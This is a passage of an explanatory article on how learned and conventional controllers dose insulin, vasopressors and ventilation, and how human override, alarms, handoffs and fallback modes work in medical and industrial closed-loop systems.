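# Human override and fallback when learned models control medical treatment and other physical processes

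## What does it mean for a learned model to control a treatment?

A physiologic closed-loop device measures something in a patient's body, computes a treatment from the measurement, delivers it and measures again, without anyone approving each step. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates these devices in the United States, gives examples in *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023): anaesthesia machines that adjust a drug based on brain activity, ventilators that adjust oxygen based on the patient's blood oxygen, infusion systems that steady blood pressure, and pumps that dose insulin based on a glucose reading. *The dawn of physiological closed-loop ventilation* (von Platen, Pomprapa and colleagues, 2020) traces the idea in ventilation to 1953, when a team fitted an iron lung with feedback control of the carbon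 dioxide its patients breathed out.

The controller is the part of the device that turns measurements into commands. For decades engineers wrote it by hand, as equations or rules. A learned controller gets some or all of its behaviour from a model fitted to data. People still need a way to stop a device that uses one, and the device still needs a safe fallback for when it cannot work as intended.

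Automated insulin delivery is the best-studied case. In type 1 diabetes, the immune system destroys the cells that make insulin, the hormone that lets muscle and fat take up glucose from the blood. Patients take replacement insulin and try to keep their glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL. Too little insulin damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves over years, while too much can cause seizures or coma far sooner, so designers fear overdoses more than underdoses.

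### One five-minute cycle

The cycle starts at the sensor, which sits under the skin and measures glucose in the fluid between cells. Glucose levels there trail those in the blood. Kushner, Bequette and colleagues put the sensor's lag at 10 to 20 minutes in *Models, Devices, Properties, and Verification of Artificial Pancreas Systems*. If blood glucose climbs by 2 mg/dL a minute after lunch and the lag is ten minutes, it has already reached 190 mg/dL when the sensor shows 170.

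The reading goes by radio to the controller, which compares it with the set point, the value the system is supposed to hold. Innolitics' *SmartAdjust technology*, a summary of the FDA clearance for one such controller, describes software that lets the user pick a target between 110 and 150 mg/dL and recalculates the dose every five minutes. The controller sends the dose to the actuator, here the insulin pump, which pushes a small amount of insulin under the skin.

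Rapid-acting insulin takes 10 to 15 minutes to start working and one to two hours to peak, according to Al-Dhaleai, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery*. Kushner and colleagues give a peak at about 75 minutes and a tail of three to five hours. With a 75-minute peak, a controller on a five-minute cycle issues fifteen more commands before the first dose peaks. Unless it keeps a running estimate of insulin on board (insulin delivered that has not yet had its effect), it will stack doses, and glucose will fall sharply hours later.

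The patient is also part of the loop, converting insulin into a change in glucose. Anything else that changes glucose, such as a meal, a run, a fever or stress, is a disturbance. Kushner and colleagues compare the task to cruise control in a car with no brakes and an accelerator that responds late and then sticks. Insulin only lowers glucose, so a controller that has given too much can only withhold the next doses and wait for the liver to release more glucose.

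Control engineers distinguish set-point tracking (reaching a new target) from disturbance rejection (returning to the existing target after something has moved the patient away from it). Von Platen and colleagues point out that clinicians rarely change targets in ventilation, so the controller's main task is disturbance rejection. Insulin control is much the same, since meals repeatedly push blood glucose away from its target.

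Patients also differ in weight and sensitivity to insulin, and each patient's insulin needs change with growth, activity, illness and time of day. A dose that suits one person at noon can be dangerous for another, or for the same person after a long walk. Learned controllers are appealing largely because a model fitted to data might capture differences that a fixed formula misses.

### Two conventional ways to compute the dose

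Most insulin controllers in clinical trials belong to one of two families, and learned controllers usually use parts of them, imitate them or serve as alternatives to them.

Proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control works from the error *e*, the gap between measured glucose and the target:

dose rate = K₁ × *e* + K₂ × (accumulated past *e*) + K₃ × (rate of change of *e*)

The proportional term grows with the present gap, the integral term with how long the gap has lasted, and the derivative term with how fast it is widening. The three K values are the gains, which engineers tune to the patient.

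The raw formula is unsafe for insulin because its output has no upper limit and can be negative when glucose falls below target, and no pump can deliver a negative dose. Designers therefore clip the output between zero and a maximum. Clipping causes a fault called integrator windup. While the pump runs at its maximum, the accumulated error keeps growing, and it then takes so long to shrink that the pump keeps delivering at full rate after the need has passed. The formula also doesn't account for insulin on board, which is insulin from earlier doses that is still active. The version that Kushner and colleagues describe as the basis of a commercial system subtracts a further term for it.

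Model predictive control (MPC), which grew up in the chemical industry, starts from a mathematical model of the patient that forecasts glucose from recent readings and doses. At every step an optimiser tries out sequences of future doses on the model and looks for the one with the lowest cost. In an early insulin version by Hovorka and colleagues, the cost was

sum of (forecast glucose − target glucose)² + (1/*k*) × sum of (change in dose rate)²

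over sixteen steps of 15 minutes, or four hours ahead, with the dose rate held between zero and a cap. A larger *k* makes swings in the dose cheaper and the controller more aggressive. The pump delivers only the first dose of the winning sequence. At the next step a new reading arrives and the whole calculation runs again. Safety limits fit naturally into this scheme, because the optimiser searches only among the doses that respect them. Some versions aim for a zone, such as 80 to 140 mg/dL, instead of a single value.

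PID reacts after glucose has changed, while MPC can act on a forecast. That forecast depends on the model, and Al-Dhaleai and colleagues warn that performance can deteriorate when the model fits the person badly. In a crossover trial comparing the two in 20 people over 27.5 hours, participants' glucose was in range 74.4% of the time under MPC and 63.7% under PID, with no significant difference in time below 70 mg/dL. The advantage is real, but the trial was very short. The review *Diabetes Technology* also gives two engineering reasons for preferring MPC: prediction offsets some of the delay, and designers can personalise the controller by changing the patient model.

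### Four meanings of "learned"

A neural network can learn to control a treatment by imitating a controller that already works. Engineers collect the doses the controller computes across many situations and train the network to give the same dose for the same inputs. The University of Virginia's Center for Diabetes Technology did this with its own model predictive control (MPC) algorithm. The center told volunteers in its consent form that the network and the original should make similar dosing decisions using different mathematics. The university's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds* (2024) reports a sixfold cut in computing demand, which could let the algorithm run inside the pump.

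A later network by Pryor and colleagues needs only 11 kilobytes of storage, against about 3,500 for the previous version. According to *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, 99% of its small automatic doses fell within 0.0317 units of the original's, and none deviated when glucose was below 70 mg/dL. The network is a close copy, but the 99% figure doesn't show how far the other 1% of doses strayed. An imitating network is convenient to check because engineers can run it side by side with the original.

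**A learned predictor can sit inside a conventional controller.** A trained network replaces the hand-written patient model in MPC, while the optimiser stays. *Robust Data-Driven Control of Artificial Pancreas Systems using Neural Networks*, by Dutta, Kushner and Sankaranarayanan, trains networks on patient data to forecast glucose and lets an optimisation routine choose the insulin dose. It uses quantile regression, which estimates the edges of the likely range as well as its middle, so that the optimiser can account for a bad outcome as well as the expected one. Networks can make the optimisation much harder to solve. One remedy is to build the network so that its forecast is linear in future doses, even if it depends on the past in a complicated way. The target, dose limits and objective function remain explicit, and an engineer who questions a dose can at least look up the forecast behind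 it.

**Reinforcement learning.** A training algorithm tries out doses, usually on simulated patients, and receives a numerical reward, such as a point for every glucose reading in range and a heavy penalty for every low one. It adjusts the policy, the mapping from recent readings to a dose, until the total reward stops rising. It may do this without copying an existing policy or making an explicit forecast. In theory, the method suits insulin dosing because each dose affects glucose for hours, and reinforcement learning is designed for sequences of decisions. *A safe-enhanced fully closed-loop artificial pancreas controller based on deep reinforcement learning* applies it to the whole control loop. *An automatic deep reinforcement learning bolus calculator for automated insulin delivery systems* (Ahmad, Beneyto and colleagues, 2024) applies it to the mealtime dose, or bolus, which today's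 systems compute from the carbohydrates that the user enters. Apart from any limits placed around the policy, designers state what they want only through the reward, so a badly chosen reward results in a badly specified treatment.

In the mildest sense of "learn", **a conventional controller adapts** by adjusting some of the numbers in its equations, while the equations stay as the engineers wrote them. In run-to-run control, the algorithm picks up a patient's routine, such as the usual time of meals, and uses it to improve the response to the next meal. *Diabetes Technology* puts the word "learn" in quotation marks when describing this. *Outpatient Randomized Crossover Comparison of Zone Model Predictive Control Automated Insulin Delivery* (2022) tested a model predictive controller that adapted weekly to the user's data and concluded that the adaptation still needed refinement.

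It is also the only one designed to change after release. An imitating network normally stays frozen, giving the same dose for the same inputs until the manufacturer ships a new version, though the mathematics doesn't require this. Boris Kovatchev, who directs the Virginia centre, told the University of Virginia that a neural network allows the algorithm to learn from the wearer's data. An imitating network that does this will drift away from the original, and the side-by-side check will no longer be good evidence that the two match.

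Manufacturers can likewise freeze a learned predictor or refit it for each user. They have the same choice with a reinforcement-learning policy, but a policy that keeps exploring in use is trying out doses on a person. Freezing also has a drawback, because a frozen network cannot adapt as the patient changes. *Intelligent Control with Artificial Neural Networks for Automated Insulin Delivery Systems* (de Farias and Bessa, 2022) describes a controller that does not fit neatly into any one of the four senses. The controller has an adaptive network inside a conventional control law, uses no model of the patient, and relies on a mathematical analysis of stability to stay safe as it changes.

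### From advice to autonomous action

How much a controller is allowed to do is separate from how it was built. A hand-written PID loop can dose a person for months without anyone approving each dose, while a reinforcement-learning network might only display suggestions.

At the low end of the scale, the machine advises by showing a dose, and a person decides and acts. One step up, it prepares the action and waits for confirmation, as when a pump has the dose loaded and delivers it at the press of a button. At the high end, it acts without being asked, and the person can override it. If the person is asleep or busy, an advisory system does nothing, while an autonomous one keeps acting, whether or not its decisions are right. Manual control has the same weakness as an advisory system. When a clinician sets a ventilator by hand, nothing adjusts the settings if the patient gets worse after the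 clinician leaves the bedside.

The scale applies to decisions, so one product can occupy several places on it. The Omnipod 5 system raises, lowers and pauses insulin delivery automatically, but its meal calculator only suggests a dose. Engineers call this arrangement a hybrid closed loop. *Fully closed-loop systems* places it late in a gradual progression: plain pumps, then pumps paired with a sensor, then pumps that suspend insulin when they predict a low, then systems that also add insulin when glucose is high. "Fully closed loop" usually refers to systems that need no meal announcements, though the term is contested. Rayhan Lal, a Stanford endocrinologist who has used such a system for years, told MedTech Dive that the name is a misnomer because the user still has work to do.

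### Override, fallback, alarm and handoff

An **override** is a person's action that stops, replaces or changes what the controller would have done. For example, someone about to go for a run might pause insulin delivery that the controller would have continued. The controller may be working perfectly, but the person has information that it lacks.

A **fallback** is the state that a system enters on its own when it detects that it cannot control the process as intended. If the controller in Innolitics' summary loses the glucose sensor's signal, it switches to a limited mode that no longer responds to glucose and delivers only basal insulin, the low background supply that a person needs between meals.

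An **alarm** is a signal to a person that a hazardous situation exists or is close. For example, a pump may sound at 3 a.m. because glucose has fallen below 70 mg/dL. The alarm does not change the dose, so it helps only if somebody wakes up and knows what to do.

A **handoff** is the transfer of control between machine and person, in either direction, and it involves information as well as authority. For example, a user in manual mode might inject insulin with a pen and then switch automation back on. If the controller has no record of the injection, it will underestimate the insulin still active in the body and may give too much. FDA therefore recommends that, before automatic control resumes, the device prompt the user for any treatment given by hand.

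These events are easy to confuse because they often happen together. When a sensor fails at night, the pump may fall back to its basal rate and sound an alarm within the same few minutes. If the user sleeps through the alarm, the controller has stopped responding to glucose but no person has taken over, so there has been no handoff.

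## Which treatments and physical processes do learned models control, and with how much freedom?

Only a few learned models have dosed a patient without a person approving the dose. Most of them gave insulin in trials that lasted hours or days, with study staff watching. Commercial insulin systems run for months in ordinary life, but they learn only a handful of numbers inside equations that engineers wrote. Blood-pressure support and ventilation still use conventional control, and learned models there mostly give advice. The learned controllers with the most freedom run industrial equipment.

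| System | Learned part | What it does alone | Who supervises | Main limit on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural-Net Artificial Pancreas (trial) | Network imitating a predictive controller | Sets insulin doses | Study staff in a hotel | 18-hour sessions |
| AIDANET (trials) | Smaller imitating network | Sets background and meal insulin | User, with staff monitoring remotely | Short trials |
| Meal-detecting pancreas (trial) | Network that detects meals, inside a predictive controller | Doses for meals it detects | Study staff | Misses some meals, imagines others |
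| Omnipod 5 (on sale) | Adapting numbers in a conventional controller | Raises, lowers and pauses background insulin | User | User confirms meal doses |
| iLet (on sale) | Adapting numbers in a conventional controller | Sets all doses | User | User announces meals |
| Adaptive brain stimulation (on sale) | None | Raises and lowers the current | Clinician, between visits | Range that the clinician sets |
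| Blood-pressure controllers (mostly research) | None | Adjust the drug infusion | Anaesthetist or intensive-care staff | Clinician's target pressure |
| Data-centre cooling | Networks that predict energy use, inside an optimiser | Changes cooling settings | Plant operators | Local control system checks each action |
| Fusion plasma | Reinforcement-learning policy | Drives the magnetic coils | Nobody can react in time | A preset part of a short experiment |

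### The Neural-Net Artificial Pancreas

The University of Virginia's predictive controller solves an optimisation problem every five minutes. According to *Neural Networks for on-chip Model Predictive Control* (Castillo, Pryor and colleagues, 2025), this is awkward inside a pump because the solver is iterative, and the number of iterations, and therefore the battery use, varies with the patient's state. A trained network replaces the solver with a single pass that always takes the same number of calculations.

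Engineers train the copy to minimise the average squared difference between its doses and the original's. Common states dominate that average, so the copy can become very accurate in them but stay inaccurate in rare states, some of which are dangerous.

Castillo and colleagues deal with this by choosing the training data more carefully. They define a distance between any two recorded situations:

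J = (weighted difference in patient state)² + (weighted difference in dose)²

The method then searches for a data set in which no two situations are closer than a threshold and every situation the controller could meet has a stored neighbour within that threshold. This removes near-duplicates. Where a small change in the patient's state changes the dose a lot, the second term increases the distance between situations, so the data set keeps more of them. The method improved the networks' accuracy fourfold, and two networks trained this way received regulatory clearance for testing in people.

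This still falls short of what engineers can offer for a conventional solver. For many solvers, mathematicians have proved that the answer lies within a known tolerance of the ideal dose. Castillo and colleagues suggest that their data sets could formally certify the quality of the training data. That would be useful, but good data doesn't by itself bound the network's error at points between the stored ones.

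ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Neural-net Artificial Pancreas (NAP)*, a copy of the trial's registration, describes how the Virginia team compared the network with the original. Fifteen adults with type 1 diabetes stayed at a hotel under supervision. All already used Control-IQ, a commercial automated system, and the team used a week of data from their own pumps to set both algorithms' starting values. During the sessions, participants wore a research pump connected to a prototype controller. Each person spent 18 hours on the network and 18 on the original, in random order, during 20-hour stays. Meals and activities were the same in both sessions, and everyone knew which algorithm was running. Syfrah (2023), another site that republishes registrations, says the sessions took place between May and September 2023.

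Al-Dhaleai and colleagues report that participants' glucose was in range 86.1% of the time with the network and 87.5% with the original algorithm, and below 70 mg/dL about 2% of the time with either. The difference of 1.4 percentage points is about 15 minutes of an 18-hour session, or three sensor readings. The crossover design strengthens the comparison because each person serves as their own control. But according to the registration, the study was too small for a formal test of non-inferiority, which would check whether the network is worse than the original by more than an agreed margin. The result is therefore consistent with the network being either equivalent to the original or slightly worse.

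The trial provided almost no evidence about rare harm, because 15 people using the system for 18 hours each adds up to only about 11 days of use. In a large US insulin trial, people on standard care had 10.8 episodes of severe hypoglycaemia (low glucose that requires another person's help) per 100 participant-years. At that rate, researchers would have to run about 300 trials of this size to expect one episode. They would probably need even more, because the team excluded anyone who had had a seizure or lost consciousness from low glucose in the previous year, as well as people who had recently had ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid when the body lacks insulin).

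*Adaptive Motif-Based Control (AMBC)* (2023), the trial protocol, lists both the original algorithm and the network as investigational, although the original had already been tested in three randomised trials. Those trials provide a reasonable amount of clinical evidence, but it applies to the network only to the extent that the network gives the same doses as the original.

### AIDANET, and how close a close copy is

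The Virginia group designed AIDANET (Automated Insulin Delivery as Adaptive NETwork) to free users from announcing meals. According to Syfrah, it includes a module that detects when the user has eaten and delivers a priming dose before glucose has risen far. The 11-kilobyte network is a version of this system.

Six adults tried it. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Safety and Feasibility Testing of a Smaller Network Version of AIDANET (MiniNET)* describes about 36 hours in a hotel followed by a week at home, with staff monitoring remotely. For comparison, the same six people spent a week on their usual commercial systems. The pilot's abstract, *Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (2025), gives these averages:

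| | Usual care | AIDANET |
|---|---|---|
| Mean glucose (mg/dL) | 168 ± 24.3 | 161.3 ± 16.7 |
| Time in range, 70–180 mg/dL | 63.3% ± 14.9% | 66.4% ± 8.3% |
| Time below 70 mg/dL | 0.9% ± 1% | 1.6% ± 1.8% |

Participants spent about 45 minutes a day longer in range with AIDANET, and about 10 minutes a day longer below range. Both differences are smaller than the spread between participants. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* says that the glycaemic outcomes favoured AIDANET, which seems generous because the pilot ran no statistical tests and participants spent more time below range with AIDANET. Still, roughly matching the control of a commercial system while mostly skipping meal announcements would be useful if the result held in a larger group.

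Two of the seven days tested other ways of handling meals. Participants' time in range was 57.1% on the day they counted carbohydrates, 70.5% on the day they used "Easy Bolus", a simplified way to request a meal dose, and 67.7% with no meal announcement. These differences are more likely to reflect the small sample, six person-days per option, than any harm from giving the controller more information. The researchers also pointed to cautious insulin settings and uncontrolled diets.

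A margin of 0.0317 units covers 99% of the network's small automatic doses, but how tight that is depends on the person. Someone who needs one unit of background insulin an hour receives about 0.083 units in each five-minute step, so the margin is more than a third of a step's dose. One error of that size hardly matters, but twelve in a row in the same direction would total 0.38 units in an hour, which could matter overnight. The 99% figure doesn't show whether the errors cancel out or accumulate. At one command every five minutes, the 1% of doses outside the margin amount to about 20 commands per person per week.

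The two algorithms showed no deviation from each other when glucose was below 70 mg/dL, which is reassuring, but this range is probably the easiest to copy because a sensible controller gives little or no insulin there. The doses that cause a low are given an hour or two earlier, when glucose still looks fine. Comparing the two algorithms' total insulin over the two hours before each low would be more informative.

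No serious adverse events occurred in the pilot, but with only six people, there would be a one-in-twenty chance of seeing none even if each person's weekly risk were as high as 39%. According to the abstract, the sample limits generalisation and larger trials are needed. Some of these have started. *AI-Based Fully Closed Loop (FCL) Achieves Improved Glycemia vs. Hybrid Closed Loop*, a conference abstract, compares AIDANET with participants' usual hybrid systems in 34 adults, young adults and adolescents at three sites. Its title claims an improvement, but participants spent only five days on AIDANET. TrialX lists a further crossover trial as recruiting, with two four-week phases, which would substantially increase exposure.

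### A network that decides when someone has eaten

A learned component can have a lot of influence without computing every dose. *Enabling fully automated insulin delivery through meal detection and size estimation* (Mosquera-Lopez, Wilson and colleagues, 2023) adds a neural network to a conventional predictive controller. The network monitors for signs of a meal, estimates its size and triggers a dose of insulin for it. In terms of the four senses, this is a learned predictor inside a conventional loop, but it can trigger a large dose by itself.

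The network detected 83.3% of meals, taking 25.9 minutes on average, but 16.6% of its detections were false and led to insulin when nobody had eaten. Because insulin can't be removed once delivered, a designer has to keep the automatic dose well below what a real meal of that size would need, which reduces the benefit. The randomised crossover trial found no significant difference between the system with the network and the ordinary predictive controller in the incremental area under the glucose curve, a measure of how far and how long glucose rises, in the four hours after unannounced meals.

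Randomised evidence on learned insulin dosing is still limited. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation* found seven randomised trials of AI-assisted insulin management in a search up to July 2026, including trials of calculators and conversational assistants as well as closed loops. Al-Dhaleai and colleagues conclude that machine learning's near-term role may be to run proven control strategies with less computation, which fairly describes the Virginia networks.

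### Commercial systems that adapt to the user

Omnipod 5 and iLet have been used far more than any experimental neural network, but they learn far less. Both are conventional controllers that adjust some of their own parameters.

Omnipod 5 estimates a person's daily insulin use from recent delivery and updates the estimate each time the user changes the disposable pump, roughly every three days. The controller raises or lowers delivery from a baseline set by this estimate, but it never learns a new way of responding to glucose. *Closed-loop therapy*, a review, tabulates two 13-week trials in children. Among 112 children aged 6 to 13, time in range rose from 52.5% to 68.0%, and time below 70 mg/dL fell from 2.2% to 1.8%. Among 80 children aged 2 to 5, time in range rose from 57.2% to 68.1%, and time below 70 mg/dL fell from 3.4% to 2.5%. Neither trial had a control group, so some of the gain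 may come from the extra attention families get in a study. The trials also can't separate the effect of the adaptation from the effect of automation itself.

The iLet takes more decisions away from the user than the Omnipod 5 does. It starts from body weight alone and works out the rest from the user's glucose readings. At meals, the user enters only whether the amount of carbohydrate is usual, more than usual or less than usual. The user cannot enter a correction dose, and so has fewer options when they disagree with the device.

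A 13-week randomised trial compared the iLet with standard care. Children's National, a US children's hospital, reports that average glycated haemoglobin, a blood measure of glucose over the preceding months, fell from 7.9% to 7.3% with the device and did not change in the control group. The iLet group also spent about 2.5 more hours a day in the target glucose range. Nearly a third of the control group already used an automated system, so the comparison was harder than one against injections alone.

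Severe hypoglycaemia, the most feared event, occurred at a rate of 17.7 events per 100 participant-years with the iLet and 10.8 with standard care, a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = 0.39). The trial followed hundreds of people for three months and still could not establish whether the device changes this rate, so the Virginia trials' clean records are limited evidence of safety.

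Systems have also achieved good results without learning. Al-Dhaleai and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 28 randomised trials in which the MiniMed 780G, whose algorithm derives from PID control, achieved the highest time in range of the commercial hybrid systems compared.

### Brain stimulation: "adaptive" usually means feedback

Deep brain stimulation treats Parkinson's disease with electrical pulses from electrodes implanted in the brain. Conventional stimulators deliver the same pulses all day, while adaptive, or closed-loop, stimulators measure brain activity through the same electrodes and change the current in response. The name "adaptive" can be confusing because, as Zahran, Fuqha and colleagues (2026) warn in *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology*, closed-loop devices may or may not contain adaptive machine learning.

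The adaptive brain stimulator that Medtronic brought to the US market in 2025 is a conventional feedback controller. It tracks the strength of a brain rhythm that tends to grow when symptoms worsen. In one mode, it raises the current when the rhythm goes above an upper threshold, lowers the current when the rhythm falls below a lower threshold, and holds it steady in between. A clinician sets both thresholds and the highest and lowest permitted current. Within that range, the device adjusts the current for months without anyone approving individual changes.

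Researchers use data-driven methods earlier, to choose which signal the device should follow. In *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation versus conventional stimulation in Parkinson's disease* (2024), a feasibility trial with four patients, Oehrn and colleagues searched each person's recordings for the brain signal that best tracked that person's symptoms, then programmed the stimulator to respond to it. The learning happened offline, and people checked its result before the device used it.

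### Blood pressure, fluids, ventilation and anaesthesia

Vasopressors are drugs that raise blood pressure by tightening blood vessels, and staff in operating theatres and intensive care adjust them constantly. *Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems* (Felippe, Dias and colleagues, 2026) groups the published automatic controllers into on–off, proportional, rule-based, PID and multi-agent systems. None of these categories requires a learned model. Manual adjustment remains standard care, even though infusions of norepinephrine, a common vasopressor, leave blood pressure outside the target range about half the time.

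These controllers can be very simple. One of them set the infusion rate with

rate (mL/h) = 3 × (10 − percentage error)

and kept the answer between 0 and 60. If the error is how far pressure lies above target, the pump runs at 30 mL/h when pressure is exactly right, stops when it is 10% too high and reaches its maximum when it is 10% too low. An anaesthetist can check that in their head. An even simpler on–off version kept 94.6% of readings within 20% of the target, but staff had to interrupt it in 7 of 60 patients because the pressure monitor failed, mostly when patients shivered. A cleverer algorithm would have had the same problem. Felippe and colleagues argue that the quality of the signal limits any controller, and that with sparse or noisy readings a cautious rule may do better than an aggressive adaptive one.

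Learned models are used in the operating theatre to give advice. The Hypotension Prediction Index, developed by Edwards Lifesciences, uses a model trained on arterial pressure waveforms to warn that blood pressure is likely to drop, and the anaesthetist decides how to respond.

The position is similar for intravenous fluids. In *Closed-Loop Controlled Fluid Administration Systems*, Avital, Snider and colleagues (2022) found ten systems described in the literature up to January 2022. None chose its own treatment goal; each either advised a clinician or worked towards a value that a clinician had set. One of the ten, Acumen Assisted Fluid Management, began as a fully closed loop for major surgery and later became a system that recommends fluid to the clinician. Avital and colleagues point out that advisory and autonomous systems can use virtually the same algorithm, and that removing the approval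 step converts one into the other. A model that only advises today therefore does so because of a decision about authority, which a manufacturer could change with little new engineering.

Human approval can also become almost automatic. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation* describes a Chinese trial of a learned model that recommended insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. Doctors adopted 98.9% of its recommendations. Over five days, patients' glucose was in range 76.4% of the time with the model and 73.6% of the time when senior endocrinologists chose the doses, a result that met the trial's test for non-inferiority. We can't tell from the adoption rate whether the doctors checked every dose and agreed with it or had stopped checking.

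The best-known commercial closed-loop ventilation modes, SmartCare/PS and INTELLiVENT-ASV, use clinical rules and equations that describe breathing. Both can change breathing support without a clinician approving each change, and INTELLiVENT-ASV can also change the oxygen level. A clinician sets the goals and can take over at the ventilator. Learned ventilation policies have so far been studied mainly in simulation and on recorded data.

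Conventional control still dominates anaesthesia. One exception is *Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Propofol Anesthesia* (2014), in which Moore, Pyeatt and colleagues let a reinforcement-learning policy control the anaesthetic propofol in human volunteers. The policy acted on the bispectral index, a number computed from brain activity that estimates how deeply someone is unconscious. The team reported more accurate and stable control than earlier publications had, but they compared their results with other groups' published figures, and they tested the policy in a controlled study, not on patients having surgery. They called for more rigorous clinical work. A learned policy could do this more than a decade ago, which suggests that the obstacle to wider use is mostly a lack of evidence and trust, not of computing power.

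### Industrial processes

Engineers outside medicine have given learned controllers more freedom. They can often try a controller on the same machine many times, and the worst result is usually a wasted batch or a damaged component.

The fastest example is a fusion experiment. A tokamak holds an extremely hot gas, or plasma, with magnetic fields, and its controller has to correct the plasma's position and shape continuously. *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) describes a policy trained in a simulator and then run on the TCV tokamak in Lausanne without further training. The policy commanded 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second.

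No operator can override the network at that speed. People chose the target shapes and the handover time beforehand. A conventional controller formed the plasma, then passed control to the network at the chosen time. The experiment lasted only seconds. A failure would end the experiment, which is acceptable in a research machine but not when the machine is treating a patient.

In 2022 Yokogawa, an automation company, and the chemical maker JSR announced that a reinforcement-learning controller had run part of a distillation process at a chemical plant in Japan for 35 days in a row. The controller took over from experienced staff, who had worked the valves by hand because conventional automatic control couldn't cope with that part of the plant. The companies reported the result themselves, and it covers one column in one plant.

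In 2016, a learned system recommended cooling settings for Google's data centres and operators applied them. The operators found that this took too much effort and supervision, so by 2018 the engineers had let the system apply the settings itself. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the newer system. Every five minutes, neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use, and an optimiser picks the best combination that meets the safety constraints. In the terms used for insulin, this is a learned predictor inside a conventional controller. The companies reported energy savings of about 12% at first and about 30% after some months, measured against their own historical baseline.

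The operators kept a good deal of control. They set the limits within which the optimiser searches, and made them narrower than the equipment required, accepting some loss of savings. The system discards actions whose outcomes its networks predict with low confidence. The data centre's own control system then checks each remaining command against the operators' limits before carrying it out. Operators can switch off AI control at any time, and the ordinary rules that ran the cooling before take over again. Those rules can keep the building cool indefinitely, though the electricity bill is somewhat higher.

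## What does the system do when automatic control can no longer be trusted?

Few medical treatments have a fallback as good as the old cooling rules in Google's data centres. An insulin pump that loses its glucose sensor at 3 a.m. still has to set a dose five minutes later, even if that dose is zero. Designers can make the device stop delivery, hold its last command, revert to a preset rate, or switch to a simpler controller or a backup sensor.

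The right fallback depends partly on what has failed. If the only sensor has failed, a simpler controller won't help, because it needs the same readings. A backup sensor would help then, but not if the fault is in the software that computes the dose. If the pump's tubing is blocked, neither works, and a person has to replace the tubing or give the drug another way. The choice also depends on what happens to the patient if treatment stops.

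### Treatments with and without a safe "off"

An insulin pump can be stopped fairly safely for a short time, because too much insulin causes harm faster than too little, and a stopped pump delivers no more. Blauw, Keith-Hynes and colleagues (2016), in *A Review of Safety and Design Requirements of the Artificial Pancreas*, recommend that users be able to stop automatic control safely for at least 15 minutes, for example to wash or to change a sensor.

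But stopping the pump doesn't remove insulin that it has already delivered. Take an invented example. A person's glucose is 180 mg/dL, they have 2 units of insulin on board, and each unit lowers their glucose by 50 mg/dL. If they eat nothing and the pump stops now, their glucose is still heading for

180 − (2 × 50) = 80 mg/dL

That is a comfortable place to land. Now suppose the sensor was reading 30 mg/dL too high, so that the true starting value was 150. The same insulin takes the person to 50, which needs treatment with sugar straight away. The pump could have stopped the moment the sensor failed and the low would still have come. Insulin can act for up to eight hours, according to Blauw and colleagues, so a dose can cause trouble long after the device has stopped giving more. (The sum assumes that background insulin and the liver's release of glucose cancel out. With the pump off, glucose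 drifts upwards, but too slowly to rely on.)

A long stop in insulin delivery creates the opposite danger, high glucose. Pump users normally take only rapid-acting insulin, so they have no slow-acting reserve under the skin when the pump stops. They can usually tolerate an hour without insulin, but may not tolerate a whole night. Omnipod's manufacturer warns that a falsely low sensor reading can cause a prolonged suspension of insulin, leading to high glucose, ketoacidosis or death.

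Vasopressors allow much less time because norepinephrine wears off within minutes. According to Felippe and colleagues, clinicians adjusting the drug by hand typically take more than two minutes to respond to low pressure, and a change in the norepinephrine rate takes three to five minutes to act. If a controller stopped the infusion whenever it lost its signal, a patient who depended on the drug could have low blood pressure for five to seven minutes even with staff nearby. The better default is to keep the infusion running and call someone.

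When a ventilator's automatic control can no longer be trusted, the fallback must keep delivering breaths and stop only the automatic changes to them. A paralysed or deeply sedated patient doesn't breathe unaided, and lack of oxygen causes serious harm within minutes. Turning off the automation is a different action from turning off the treatment, and a device that combines them in one button is dangerous for any treatment that can't be stopped safely.

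| Treatment | If delivery stops | Time before serious harm | What the fallback should preserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin | Glucose rises, and ketoacidosis can follow | Hours | Background insulin, after a short pause at most |
| Norepinephrine | Blood pressure falls | Minutes, if the patient depends on it | An infusion close to the recent rate |
| Propofol during surgery | The patient may wake | Minutes | Enough drug to keep the patient unconscious |
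| Ventilation | Breathing stops, if the patient can't breathe unaided | Minutes | Breaths at fixed settings |

### Holding the last command, or going back to a preset rate

Radio links often drop out, and a pump that changed mode at every missed reading would be unusable. The simplest response to a short gap is to keep following the controller's last command. How long that stays safe depends on the command.

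Suppose the person in the example normally gets 0.05 units of background insulin every five minutes. After a meal the controller raises this to 0.15 units, and then the sensor signal disappears. Each further step at the held rate delivers 0.10 units more than the background need:

- After 20 minutes, the excess is 4 × 0.10 = 0.4 units, enough to lower glucose by 20 mg/dL.
- After two hours, it is 24 × 0.10 = 2.4 units, enough to lower glucose by 120 mg/dL.

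Only the first figure is tolerable. Blauw and colleagues reach a similar limit, concluding that a controller should cope with a few missing values but stop computing doses after about 10 to 20 minutes without receiving a value.

Holding the last command is riskiest when the controller was reacting to something extreme. Under the simple blood-pressure rule described earlier, the pump runs at its maximum of 60 mL/h when pressure is 10% below target. If the signal is lost then, holding the command keeps the pump at maximum while the patient's pressure recovers and then overshoots the target. Holding the average rate from the last several minutes would be safer because the controller's last reaction would have less effect on it.

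A related method holds the last *reading* and lets the controller keep computing doses from it. This is worse over long gaps because the dose can keep changing without any new measurement. If a PID controller is fed a frozen glucose reading of 180, it computes the same error at every step, so its integral term keeps growing and the dose climbs. Felippe and colleagues accept "last value held" only for very short gaps, and warn that during a prolonged dropout, stale values create false confidence that the loop is stable.

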